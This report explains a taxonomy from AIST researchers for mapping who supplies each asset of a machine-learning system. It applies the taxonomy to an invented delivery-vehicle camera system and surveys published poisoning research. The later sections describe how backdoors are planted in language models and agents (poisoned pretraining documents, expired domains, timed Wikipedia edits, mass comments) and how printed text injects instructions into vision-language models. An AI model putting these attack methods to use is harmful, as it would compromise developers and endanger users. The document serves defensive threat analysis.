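| Data poisoning | Data source, dataset | The same, plus the learning mechanism and the trained model |
| Model poisoning | Pre-trained model, learning mechanism, trained model | The same |
| Attacks through the input | System, data source for operation, data for operation | The data source and data for operation, the access control, pre-processing and post-processing programs, and the machine-learning component |
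| All attacks | Any of the above | Monitoring program, other conventional software, specification, computing environment and operating organisation |

Tracing back matters most when somebody exploits a poisoned model, for example by giving it an input that contains a backdoor trigger. The attack happens during operation, and its immediate cause is a weakness in the machine-learning component, but Kawamoto and colleagues consider the essential controls to be those on the five development assets, from the data source to the trained model. An operator can try to filter out inputs that contain triggers, but Kawamoto and colleagues found that researchers had paid less attention to this.

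Each weakness has a matching control, and the number after the "C" in the control's code identifies the asset, so C2.3 is a control on the dataset (A2). The paper's final tables list about fifty controls by asset. A developer can look up the dataset and find measures against poisoning next to measures against model extraction and leakage of training data.

Kawamoto and colleagues also mark controls that researchers have not studied enough. Eleven entries have this mark, six of them for controls against sponge attacks. The practical defence against those attacks is to monitor the model's computing time and energy use and stop any computation that exceeds a limit. No control against data or model poisoning has the mark, which means only that research on these controls exists.

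Some controls work against each other. Certain techniques that make a model more robust against adversarial examples also make it leak more about its training data. Keeping the specification secret gives attackers less information, but it can make the system less transparent and its owners harder to hold to account.

### Data poisoning from start to finish

Suppose a company buys a labelled dataset and trains its own model on it. The data provider, one of the company's developers or an external attacker could poison the dataset. The manager of the data source, if it has one, or an outsider with access to the source could also spoil the data before the provider collects them.

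Poisoning can do two kinds of damage besides making the model malfunction or waste resources. In a *functionality change* attack, the attacker makes the model learn a different task than intended. One well-known attacker added many biased examples to a training dataset, and the resulting model produced discriminatory output. In an *information embedding* attack, the attacker prepares a later leak by putting sensitive information into the dataset or altering the data so that the finished model reveals more about its training examples.

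These attacks differ in how much data the attacker has to change. A functionality change usually requires changing many examples, but the attacker may not need to know anything about the learning mechanism. The other kinds can require fewer changes if the attacker knows the training algorithm and hyperparameters.

The company can apply controls at four assets.

| Asset | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|
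| Data source and dataset | C1.1, C2.1: assess trustworthiness | Check digital signatures, the provider's reputation and the way the provider collected and processed the data |
| Data source and dataset | C1.2, C2.2: prevent or limit tampering | Fix weaknesses in machine-learning libraries and the development environment |
| Data source and dataset | C1.3, C2.3: detect poisoning | Search for outliers, inspect the contents |
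| Dataset | C2.4a: make the data more resilient | Add more examples or altered copies of existing ones |
| Learning mechanism | C4.1: train in a way that resists poisoning | Ensemble learning, randomised smoothing |
| Trained model | C5.3: remove or reduce the effects | Prune the network and retrain it, or combine the model with others |

If the data provider itself is dishonest, checking the dataset's signature will not reveal the poisoning, because the signature is genuine. Reviewing the provider's reputation and working methods might raise doubts, but a provider with a good reputation would probably pass. Measures against break-ins do not help either, because the company accepted the poisoned data itself.

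The company can next try to detect the poisoned examples by searching for outliers and removing examples that differ strongly from the rest. This works when the attacker has added only a few poisoned examples. If the attacker has changed a large part of the dataset, the poisoned examples may not stand out, and the company then has a better chance of noticing the change by inspecting the contents, automatically or by hand.

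If some poisoned examples get through, the company can still reduce their influence. Adding more training data dilutes them without lowering the model's accuracy. Bootstrap aggregating, a form of ensemble learning, trains several models on different random samples of the data and combines their answers. A few poisoned examples then affect some models more than others. Randomised smoothing adds random noise and combines the results, so small manipulations have less effect.

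The company's last opportunity is after training, when it can try to remove the poison from the model itself, even if it has not found the poisoned examples. This matters for backdoors and targeted attacks, which rarely show up in tests. Kawamoto and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of controls and advise developers who cannot trust a dataset to process it even when detection tools have found nothing.

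A company that collects its own data in an open environment has no provider to assess, and Kawamoto and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unable to keep poisoned examples out of its training data. The company therefore depends more on detection, robust training and clean-up.

### What the tables leave out

The tables cover only centralised supervised learning, in which one developer trains the model in one place. Kawamoto and colleagues leave unsupervised, semi-supervised, reinforcement, online and distributed learning to future work. Leaving out distributed learning affects the list of providers most because in federated learning, for example, many participants train on their own data and send updates to a shared model. Each participant could send a poisoned update, but the table of situations has no row for updates.

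Kawamoto and colleagues also limit themselves to deliberate attacks that work through the trained model. Their tables leave out accidental errors, such as a labelling firm's staff confusing two categories, though these can do as much damage as an attack. The tables include break-ins only as pre-attacks.

Unlike STRIDE-AI, the method produces no risk scores. Kawamoto and colleagues tell developers to prioritize threats, because nobody can implement every control, but don't say how. A developer who has filled in the table may have a dozen possible attackers and no guidance on whether to worry more about the model provider or the data provider.

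The AIST table lists the system operator as the only possible provider of the computing environment. Many operators rent their machines from a cloud company, which could copy the model or alter it while it runs. In 2022, Kempka and Schaad had already named the cloud operator as a party to consider. The table covers a cloud company that offers training as a service, because the company then counts as a provider of the learning mechanism. It omits a company that only rents out machines, whether for development or operation. The simplest remedy is to add "cloud company" as a second possible provider of the computing environment and to add a row for the machines used in training.

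The table has no provider rows for the seven parts of the system either. It lists the developer and the operator as providers of the whole system, so it omits an outside supplier of a pre-processing program. It also treats "data provider" as a single role, although a broker may have bought photographs from one firm and labels from another. A developer who wants to include these parties has to split the rows.

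Kawamoto and colleagues did not try the method on a real system. The paper contains no evidence on how long the tables take to fill in or whether developers who use them find attackers they would otherwise have missed.

### The method in AIST's guidelines

AIST also publishes the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* for companies that build products with machine learning. The guideline is voluntary, but a company that commissions a system can write it into the contract as a requirement for its contractor. The first edition appeared in Japanese in June 2020, and three more Japanese editions followed in July 2021, August 2022 and December 2023.

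The second edition of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (English version, 2022) classifies attacks by the damage they cause and the attacker's method, whereas the 2023 paper starts from the assets and their providers. AIST advises developers to analyse threats with attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps leading to it, and tells them to confirm the reliability of any third party that supplies data during operation. Kawamoto and colleagues designed their taxonomy to be compatible with this edition.

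The third English edition came out on 20 January 2023, one day after the date on the second version of the paper. Kawamoto drew on both documents in a talk abstract, *A Taxonomy of Security Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of AI Systems*, and wrote that managing a system's qualities is complicated partly because some stakeholders can be attackers.

The fourth edition of AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023) includes counterparts to both provider tables. One lists typical assets and the stakeholders who may handle them. The other lists, for each threat, the assets on the attack surface, the phase when the attack happens, the possible attackers and their means. AIST derives the attackers the same way the paper does. Because the data provider handles the training dataset, developers should consider that the provider might poison it.

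The guideline refers to stakeholders who *handle* an asset, whereas the paper's table lists those who *provide* it. "Handle" is usefully wider because it includes a labelling firm or a contractor who cleans data for somebody else. The guideline is narrower on insiders, though, because AIST leaves damage from the malice or negligence of developers and operators to conventional controls, while Kawamoto and colleagues include both groups among the possible attackers.

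AIST also recommends security risk assessments when the developer defines the requirements, when the external specification is complete and when the developer verifies the design. Developers should review all their controls at least once a year. If they rely on a standard or guideline, they should contractually require every supplier in the chain to follow it. A developer with a map of providers can use these reviews to check whether any supplier has changed.

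Later Japanese guidance still refers to the fourth edition. The *Data quality management guidebook* from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has an appendix on it.

The fourth edition contains only short warnings about generative models and leaves a fuller analysis to later work. In May 2025 AIST published a separate guideline, *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン*, on systems that use large language models and other generative AI. It is mainly for companies that build on somebody else's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other developers adapt to their own uses. According to AIST, these companies take no direct part in building the model and can manage quality only from the tuning stage onwards. In the table of situations, their pre-trained model therefore always comes from a model provider. That provider also chose the original training data and learning mechanism, so the companies depend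 on it for assets that the developer in the 2023 table could obtain or inspect separately.

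## The method applied to a delivery vehicle's camera system

This example uses an invented company that delivers parcels in its own vehicles. Cameras on each vehicle detect road signs and pedestrians so that the vehicle can slow down or stop. The company both develops and operates the system, which has no separate end-users.

To build the first model, the company buys a dataset of labelled street photographs from a vendor. It downloads a public pre-trained model and trains it further on the photographs, using outside software and a rented training service. Later, the vehicles' cameras supply the operating data, and the company labels some of those pictures for retraining.

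Starting from somebody else's model is common. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models, and 24.3% said they used none. Only 9.2% worked for carmakers or their suppliers, so the figures may not hold for vehicles.

### Twenty-one pairs of asset and attacker

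The company picks one situation for each of the twelve assets, then uses the 2023 rules to list each asset's possible attackers. In the last two columns, "developers" and "operators" mean the company's own staff.

| Asset | Who provides it | Situation | Possible attackers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Nobody (roads the vendor photographs) | S1b | External attacker | 1 |
| Dataset | Data vendor | S2a | External attacker, developers, data vendor | 3 |
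| Pre-trained model | Its publisher | S3a | External attacker, developers, publisher | 3 |
| Learning mechanism | Software supplier and training service | S4a | External attacker, developers, learning mechanism provider | 3 |
| Trained model | The company | S5 | External attacker, developers | 2 |
| System | The company | S6 | External attacker, developers, operators | 3 |
| Data source for operation | Nobody (roads on the delivery routes) | S7b | External attacker | 1 |
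| Data for operation | The company | S8c | External attacker, operators | 2 |
| Computing environment and operating organisation | The company | S9 | None listed | 0 |
| System output | Nobody | S10 | None listed | 0 |
| Data source for additional learning | Nobody (the delivery routes again) | S11b | External attacker | 1 |
| Dataset for additional learning | The company | S12b | External attacker, developers | 2 |
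| Total | | | | 21 |

The total agrees with Kawamoto and colleagues' published attacker table. That table contains 29 different pairs for the ten assets that have attackers, counting the original data and the data for additional learning separately. Eight of them do not apply to this company, which leaves 21. Nobody manages its three data sources, it has no end-user (who appears twice in the table) and no outside provider of operating data or of data for additional learning, and it does not pass a pre-trained model on to other developers.

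External attackers account for ten of the 21 pairs, the company's own staff for eight and outside providers for three. A driver who tapes a printed pattern over a lens counts as an operator. If the same people develop and operate the system, the two staff pairs for the system merge and the total falls to 20.

The software supplier and the training service share one role in the AIST table, so the list has only one pair for both. A team that wants to vet them separately should list each one. The training service also receives the dataset and returns the trained model, so it could tamper with either, although the list pairs it only with the learning mechanism.

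### Five pairs fewer

Suppose the company decides to rely less on suppliers. It photographs the streets and labels the pictures itself, trains a model from scratch and writes its own learning mechanism. Five pairs vanish:

- the data vendor and the dataset
- the publisher and the pre-trained model
- the external attacker and the pre-trained model
- the developers and the pre-trained model
- the learning mechanism provider and the learning mechanism

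Three of these involve the pre-trained model, which doesn't exist in this case and so can't be attacked. The company now provides the dataset and the learning mechanism, but its developers and external attackers can still tamper with both. Of the remaining 16 pairs, nine involve an external attacker and seven involve the company's staff.

The company gets down to 16 pairs only if it trains the model on its own machines, because Kawamoto and colleagues count a rented training service as a provider of the learning mechanism. It must also take the photographs itself, since a firm that sold it unlabelled ones would still be a data provider. Development software is also part of the learning mechanism, so a company that writes its own training program but runs it on PyTorch still has an outside provider and 17 pairs. Few companies would write a replacement for PyTorch, so 17 is probably more realistic.

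The three pairs for the roads remain under either plan, because changing suppliers does not change who has access to a public street. Training from scratch usually takes more pictures, so the company may come to depend more on the pictures its cameras take there.

The survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that many developers could overlook this kind of exposure. Although 71.6% of participants said that third parties could not access their training data, at least 42% of that group took some of the data from public sources, where somebody could have tampered with it before collection.

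### Ranking the pairs

The company cannot give all 21 pairs equal attention, so it has to rank them. It could use ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) explains that an analyst using the standard rates the possible harm to road users in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The analyst also rates how feasible the attack is, from very low to high, and combines harm and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.

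The standard includes three example methods for rating feasibility. In one, the analyst adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Suppose the company's analyst applies this to a backdoor in the purchased dataset. The analyst estimates that the attack takes up to a month (4 points), an expert (6), some restricted knowledge (3) and standard equipment (0). The vendor has the data on its own computers, so opportunity adds nothing:

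4 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 13, which is high.

An external attacker has to break in first. If the analyst rates that opportunity as difficult, the rating adds 10 points and brings the total to 23, which means low feasibility. The two pairs involve the same asset and the same tampering, but their feasibility ratings are two grades apart.

However, the result is fragile. If the analyst thinks the work would take up to six months, time alone adds 17 points, and the vendor's total rises to 26, which gives a rating of very low. Breier and Hou found the same problem with attacks on vehicle electronics. One of their examples could receive any of the four ratings, depending on the attacker and on how much others had already published about the attack.

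Another of the standard's example methods gives a very low rating to any attack that requires physical access. An analyst who counted putting tape on a road sign as physical access would put one of the easiest attacks at the bottom of the list.

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured attacks on models for autonomous vehicles and concluded that no single value can represent the attacker's effort. They used four values that the analyst must interpret separately. The company may therefore do better to write down its reasons than to rely on a total. It should also consider motive, which is not one of the five factors in the points method.

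One plausible ranking of five pairs, each with one control from the AIST list, looks like this:

| Rank | Pair | Access | Motive | Possible damage | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | External attacker, roads in operation | Anyone on the route, without a break-in | Prank or grudge | Passing vehicles miss a sign or a pedestrian | C7.3: compare detected signs with a map and report differences |
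| 2 | Publisher, pre-trained model | Full control before the download | Unknown | A backdoor in every vehicle | C3.4: prune the model and retrain it on trusted pictures |
| 3 | Data vendor, dataset | Full control before delivery | Weak, unless somebody bribes the vendor | A backdoor in every vehicle | C2.3: search the data for poisoned examples before use |
| 4 | External attacker, roads for additional learning | Anyone on the route, but through few pictures | Prank or grudge | Errors in every vehicle after retraining | C1.3: inspect new pictures that contradict older ones |
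| 5 | Training service, learning mechanism | Full control during training | Weak, since discovery would cost it customers | A backdoor in every vehicle | C4.2: review how the service protects its training programs |

The external attacker on the delivery routes ranks first because the attack is easy and could injure someone immediately. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews physical attacks that make detectors misread signs or overlook pedestrians. Checking the camera's readings against a map is only a partial control, because it can reveal a false speed limit but not a missed pedestrian. Kawamoto and colleagues also suggest moving a system to a different location to reduce malicious input. A delivery company can change its route, but the vehicle still has to reach the customer's street.

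The same external attacker ranks lower for additional learning, because a few altered signs appear in only a small share of the pictures. The delivery routes are still a better target than the roads in the first dataset, because anyone can watch where the vehicles go each day, whereas an attacker would have to guess which streets the vendor would photograph.

The publisher ranks above the vendor because the company knows less about the publisher. The vendor has a contract and a reputation to lose, while the publisher of a public model may be anonymous. The company should also download the model in a format that contains only weights. This prevents hidden code from running when someone loads the file, but it would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

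An experiment on traffic signs helps show how much harm the data vendor could do. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) made small changes to every training picture in a German dataset. A network trained on these pictures recognised only 10.6% of clean signs, compared with 99.90% for one trained on unaltered pictures. Changes of that strength were slightly visible, and the faintest changes lowered accuracy only to 52.10%. When 5% of the pictures were left unaltered, accuracy was above 90%.

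This attack therefore requires control of almost the whole dataset, which the vendor has and most intruders would not. The company could weaken the attack by adding some of its own photographs to the dataset. It could also detect the damage by testing the model on its own photographs, since test pictures from the vendor might contain the same changes. Hapuarachchi and colleagues raised accuracy from 10.6% to 96.05% by replacing the poisoned pictures with greyscale, recoloured and inverted copies before training. The vendor's ranking is based on the risk of a backdoor, which an ordinary accuracy test would not detect.

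*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* advises buyers to keep such data on an isolated system, scan it for poisoning and malicious content, and move it to their own systems only after it passes. This supply-chain guidance comes from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in seven other countries. The current version dates from March 2026 (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026).

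A team that cared most about the number of vehicles affected could defend putting the publisher first instead, because a backdoor in the pre-trained model could reach the whole fleet. The AIST table gives no rule for weighing a likely accident on one street against an unlikely failure across the fleet. The team also has to judge for itself how far to trust a supplier, what an attacker might want and how much to spend on each control.

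The pairs differ in how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, so the fall from 21 pairs to 16 does not mean that the company has removed a quarter of its risk. If the company hires fifty people to label pictures, "developers, dataset" remains one pair, though many more people can now alter the data. Bringing the work in-house could even raise the risk if the vendor had better security.

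"External attacker" also covers different kinds of people. Breier and Hou distinguish workshop staff, who may have a vehicle for days and the tools to work on it, from a thief with a few minutes and an analyst who buys a spare unit and studies it without a time limit. For the delivery company, the analyst might be someone who buys a retired vehicle with the model still on its computer.

### Questions for filling in the table

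NCSC-NZ attaches a "key question" to each risk, such as how an organisation verifies that nobody has compromised a saved model. A team can answer such questions more precisely once it knows who supplied the model, so the following list starts with providers. Its questions about competitors, detection and recovery are adapted from ones that Marshall and colleagues wrote for Microsoft's reviewers.

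1. Who provides each of the twelve assets, and does any asset come from more than one party?
2. Where the answer is "nobody", does the asset not exist, or does it exist without anyone in control of it?
3. Who handled the asset before the provider delivered it, for example as a photographer, labeller or broker?
4. Which parts of the learning mechanism come from outside, including libraries and rented services?
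5. Which members of staff can change an asset without a second person noticing?
6. Who are the external attackers for this system, and what would each have to do to reach the asset?
7. What would each possible attacker gain, and how would the team itself attack these data sources if it wanted to harm a competitor?
8. Would a successful attack affect one user or vehicle, or all of them?
9. If somebody had tampered with the data or the model, how would the team find out?
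10. Could the team trace a bad example to the point where it entered the dataset, and return to an earlier model?
11. Which changes of supplier, software or location would require the team to fill in the table again?

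## Assets that nobody provides or manages

"Nobody" appears six times in the 2023 table, with three different meanings. Kawamoto and colleagues explain only the first, so the other two are interpretations of their table.

| Meaning of "nobody" | Assets | What the developer can do with the row |
|---|---|---|
| No one controls the source | Data sources for development, operation and additional learning | Keep it, with the external attacker as the suspect |
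| The system does not use the asset | Pre-trained model, dataset for additional learning | Cross it out |
| The system makes the asset itself | System output | Protect the system, since there is no supplier to check |

The second meaning is less certain for the additional-learning dataset than for the pre-trained model. Some systems retrain on their own operating data without anyone selecting the examples, as the 2006 intrusion detector did. A developer could also say that nobody provides that dataset. Anyone who can send data to such a system can influence its next version, so the developer should not cross out the row.

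When nobody manages a data source, there is one fewer possible attacker, but also one fewer person who could protect the data. For example, if a company photographs road signs on a rented test track, the track's manager could tamper with the signs, but could also lock the gate, keep a list of visitors and report damage. Nobody has that role on a public road, so the data are easier to tamper with.

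### Altered road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, assumed an attacker who has no access to the vehicle and can change only the objects around it. They designed black and white stickers to look like graffiti so that passers-by would ignore them.

A sticker has to work from many distances and angles, in changing light, and after a printer has altered its colours. Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for the change δ that minimises

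λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average of J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y*).

The mask M confines the change to sticker-shaped areas of the sign, and the first term keeps it small. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the classifier's loss for the answer the attacker wants, y*, averaged over many photographs x of the sign. T turns and shifts the sticker to match each photograph.

With these stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer, such as a 45 mph speed limit, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifiers themselves and knew their parameters, so the experiment did not show that a production car would make the same mistake.

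Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used published methods, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four commercial car models. They prepared the attacks on public sign-recognition models because manufacturers do not publish theirs. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. Where an attack did work on a commercial car, though, it could succeed every time.

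One likely reason for the failures is that once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign and its position in memory until it has driven past. An attacker hiding a sign must therefore prevent recognition throughout the approach, whereas an attacker showing a false sign needs the car to recognise it only once. Suppose the car makes ten independent attempts to recognise a sign. If hiding works 90% of the time at each attempt, it works for the whole approach with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. If a false sign works only 10% of the time at each attempt, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%. Successive attempts on the same sign are not independent in practice, but repetition still makes hiding a sign harder and showing a false one easier.

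*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a later experiment that fits this pattern. Researchers placed artificially generated signs in front of production vehicles and beside the road. They drove each vehicle past the signs ten times and moved it away between trials to clear its memory. The vehicles' displays showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning.

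The memory protects cars against hidden signs even though nobody manages the road, so a developer can partly make up for the lack of a defender through the system's design. But the memory also makes a false sign more effective, because the mistake stays in it.

### Writing that a model takes as an instruction

An attacker needs an optimisation program to make this kind of sticker and a model to test the sticker on. Many newer systems use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and can read writing in a scene. An attacker may need only a printed sentence to attack these systems. This is a physical form of prompt injection, in which text in a model's data acts as an instruction.

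*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports attack success rates above 80% across the models tested in real surroundings. Lighting had little effect on success, but distance had more because the letters became too small to read. An attacker can compensate by using larger letters.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines wearable devices that describe the surroundings to their user. In one digital test, the researchers added text to pictures of exit signs. If the real exit was on the left, an attack succeeded only if the model sent the user to the right without saying that its answer came from the added text. Attacks worked best when the model had to make a judgement or give directions. The researchers concluded that current models have difficulty telling writing in the surroundings from what the user wants.

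Robots that plan with such a model have the same weakness. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studies notes left in view of a robot's camera. A note can change how the model divides a task into steps, without the attacker touching the robot's software or network. Unlike a road, a robot's workspace often has a manager, who can at least decide who enters. The developer should ask who can put writing in front of the camera, which may include visitors, customers and anyone who sends a parcel.

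### Web addresses that change hands

The web is the largest data source that developers treat as unmanaged. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker with little money and no inside help could get false examples into a dataset that people use.

Because of storage, privacy or copyright concerns, the maintainers of many image datasets publish only a web address and a caption for each picture, and each developer downloads the pictures later. The AIST table would count the maintainer as the data provider, but the pictures come from whoever controls each address on the day of the download.

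People lease domain names, and when a lease lapses, anyone can take over the name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address. They looked for domains that had no record in the internet's address system and that a registrar offered for sale, then calculated how many pictures an attacker could control for $1,000. These are five of the datasets in their updated results.

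| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | At least 0.02% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be exposed too. The maintainers of COYO-700M spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the domains hosting its pictures expired in the meantime. On the day it was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000. For LAION-400M, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures, or about 40,000, for $60 a year.

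Buying an expired domain that hosted a dataset's pictures lets an attacker poison the dataset only if people still download those pictures. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests and answered each one with an error message. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of a dataset's pictures on their domains and at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

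They then simulated the damage on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the total, but kept the captions, which someone who buys a domain cannot change. They chose pictures whose captions already suited the attack and whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total. The trained model misclassified a target image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter treat a harmless image as obscene, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

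Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only such domain they found belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements on it. The search covered a small part of the web data in use and could have missed an attacker whose pictures resembled the originals.

The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of every picture, so that the developer's software can discard any file that has changed. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

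Hashes help only if somebody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already included hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download the datasets didn't check them. A strict check can also discard many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing.

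### Edits timed for a snapshot

Unlike a road, Wikipedia has volunteers who usually remove vandalism quickly. But developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia rather than on the live site, so an edit that is present when a snapshot is taken stays in it even if a volunteer removes the edit from the site a minute later.

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict when a Wikipedia snapshot will copy each article. The English edition's snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software copied articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed, so an article copied nine hours into one snapshot would be copied about nine hours into the next. The predictions were mostly within 30 minutes of the estimated true time. About 32% of the reversals of bad edits took more than an hour.

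From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for the other language editions they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These estimates hold only if Wikipedia does nothing to stop a mass of edits. Account blocks and limits on editing speed would probably keep an attacker well below these percentages, but an attacker may need only a few articles.

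Wikipedia could make the attack harder by snapshotting articles in random order, or by holding back a snapshot until trusted editors have had time to correct it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that randomizing the order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles if vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect. This assumes that the attacker does not keep restoring the edit.

NSA and partner agencies (2025) drew heavily on this research in their May guidance on securing the data used in AI systems. The guidance still describes snapshots as taken at known times, twice a month, and recommends the same remedies. It also sorts web data into three kinds by how much control anyone has over it.

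| Kind of dataset | Example | Who can check it | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated list | LAION-2B | The curator, at the time of listing | Publish hashes and check them at download |
| Collected snapshot | Wikipedia | Editors, given enough time | Randomise or delay the snapshot |
| Web crawl | Pages gathered automatically | No trusted curator | Trust only what many sites agree on |

A web crawl has no approved original, so nobody can compute a hash to check it against. The agencies advise organisations not to use web crawls until some system for establishing trust exists, unless they can examine the data properly. Few developers of large language models could follow this advice, because they rely on crawls for most of their text.

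### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers had usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that size protected large models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. Each model received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in training. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

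The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, as in an earlier experiment, attacking that model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

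The backdoor was simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Work in 2026 suggests that 250 poisoned documents is not a general threshold.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful attack, in which an agent (a model that runs commands on a user's computer) downloads and runs an attacker's script. They poisoned only the initial training text, then turned the model into an agent with clean data. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack on a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on only 1.4% of test prompts, in a single training run.

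Poisoning 200 times as much of the text, or 0.1%, raised the average rate to 10.5% for the rare string. The rate reached 92.7% when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. The rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters. The most effective documents stated the false rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software update, so a filter for suspicious conversations would miss them.

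*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that the amount of clean data also matters in fine-tuning. The hidden behaviour was to answer "Michael" in German. One model showed it at most 4.0% of the time when trained on 100,000 poisoned examples alone, and needed clean examples to learn it. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough but 400 were not. Too much clean data weakened the attack when there were only 500 poisoned examples, but with 1,500 the attack still worked alongside 400,000 clean ones.

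A common piece of advice, given by both Kawamoto and colleagues and the 2025 guidance, is to add clean data to dilute the poison. Dilution can work when very few examples are poisoned, but a developer who does not know how many are poisoned cannot tell whether more clean data will weaken the backdoor or help the model learn it.

### From a comment to a training set

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who owns no website and posts comments on other people's. They estimated the chance that a comment attempted on a random page would end up in a training set:

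- 3.4% of the 181,857 crawled pages they examined had comments.
- 71.9% of the comments on such pages survived when software extracted the text.
- 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplied together, these give about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page doesn't accept comments. If the attacker tries only pages with open comments, and every site accepts the post, about 6,300 comments would be enough. Either number is feasible with automated posting.

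Graf and colleagues simulated the comments rather than posting them on real sites, whose defences against automated posting might stop many of them. They also used a single set of filters. Advertisements, another way to place text on other people's pages, did not work because their text never reached the extracted data.

The effect on a finished model was small. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, comments making up 0.1% of the training text raised the preference for the attacker's favoured brand from 52.5% to 71.5%. After further training on clean instructions, the preference was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. Larger models kept less of the planted behaviour after such training in this experiment, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more. The two experiments planted different behaviours in different ways, so neither result is enough to predict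 what would happen in a much larger model.

Comments also weaken the agencies' advice to trust claims that many sites agree on, because one person can use a program to post the same claim on thousands of unrelated sites.

### Abandoned and invented names

An attacker can take over an expired domain by registering it. Account names on model hubs, the websites from which developers download pre-trained models, can have the same problem. A program typically requests a model by the publisher's account name and the model's name. If the publisher deletes the account and the hub lets somebody else register the name, programs written for the old model will fetch whatever the new holder uploads. The developer's table will still list the original publisher as the model provider.

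Language models that write code sometimes call for a package (ready-made software from a public registry) that does not exist, so nobody owns its name. An attacker who notices that models tend to invent a particular name can register it, upload malicious code and wait for developers to install it. If a training program uses the package, the attacker becomes a provider of the learning mechanism, although the developer never chose them as a supplier.

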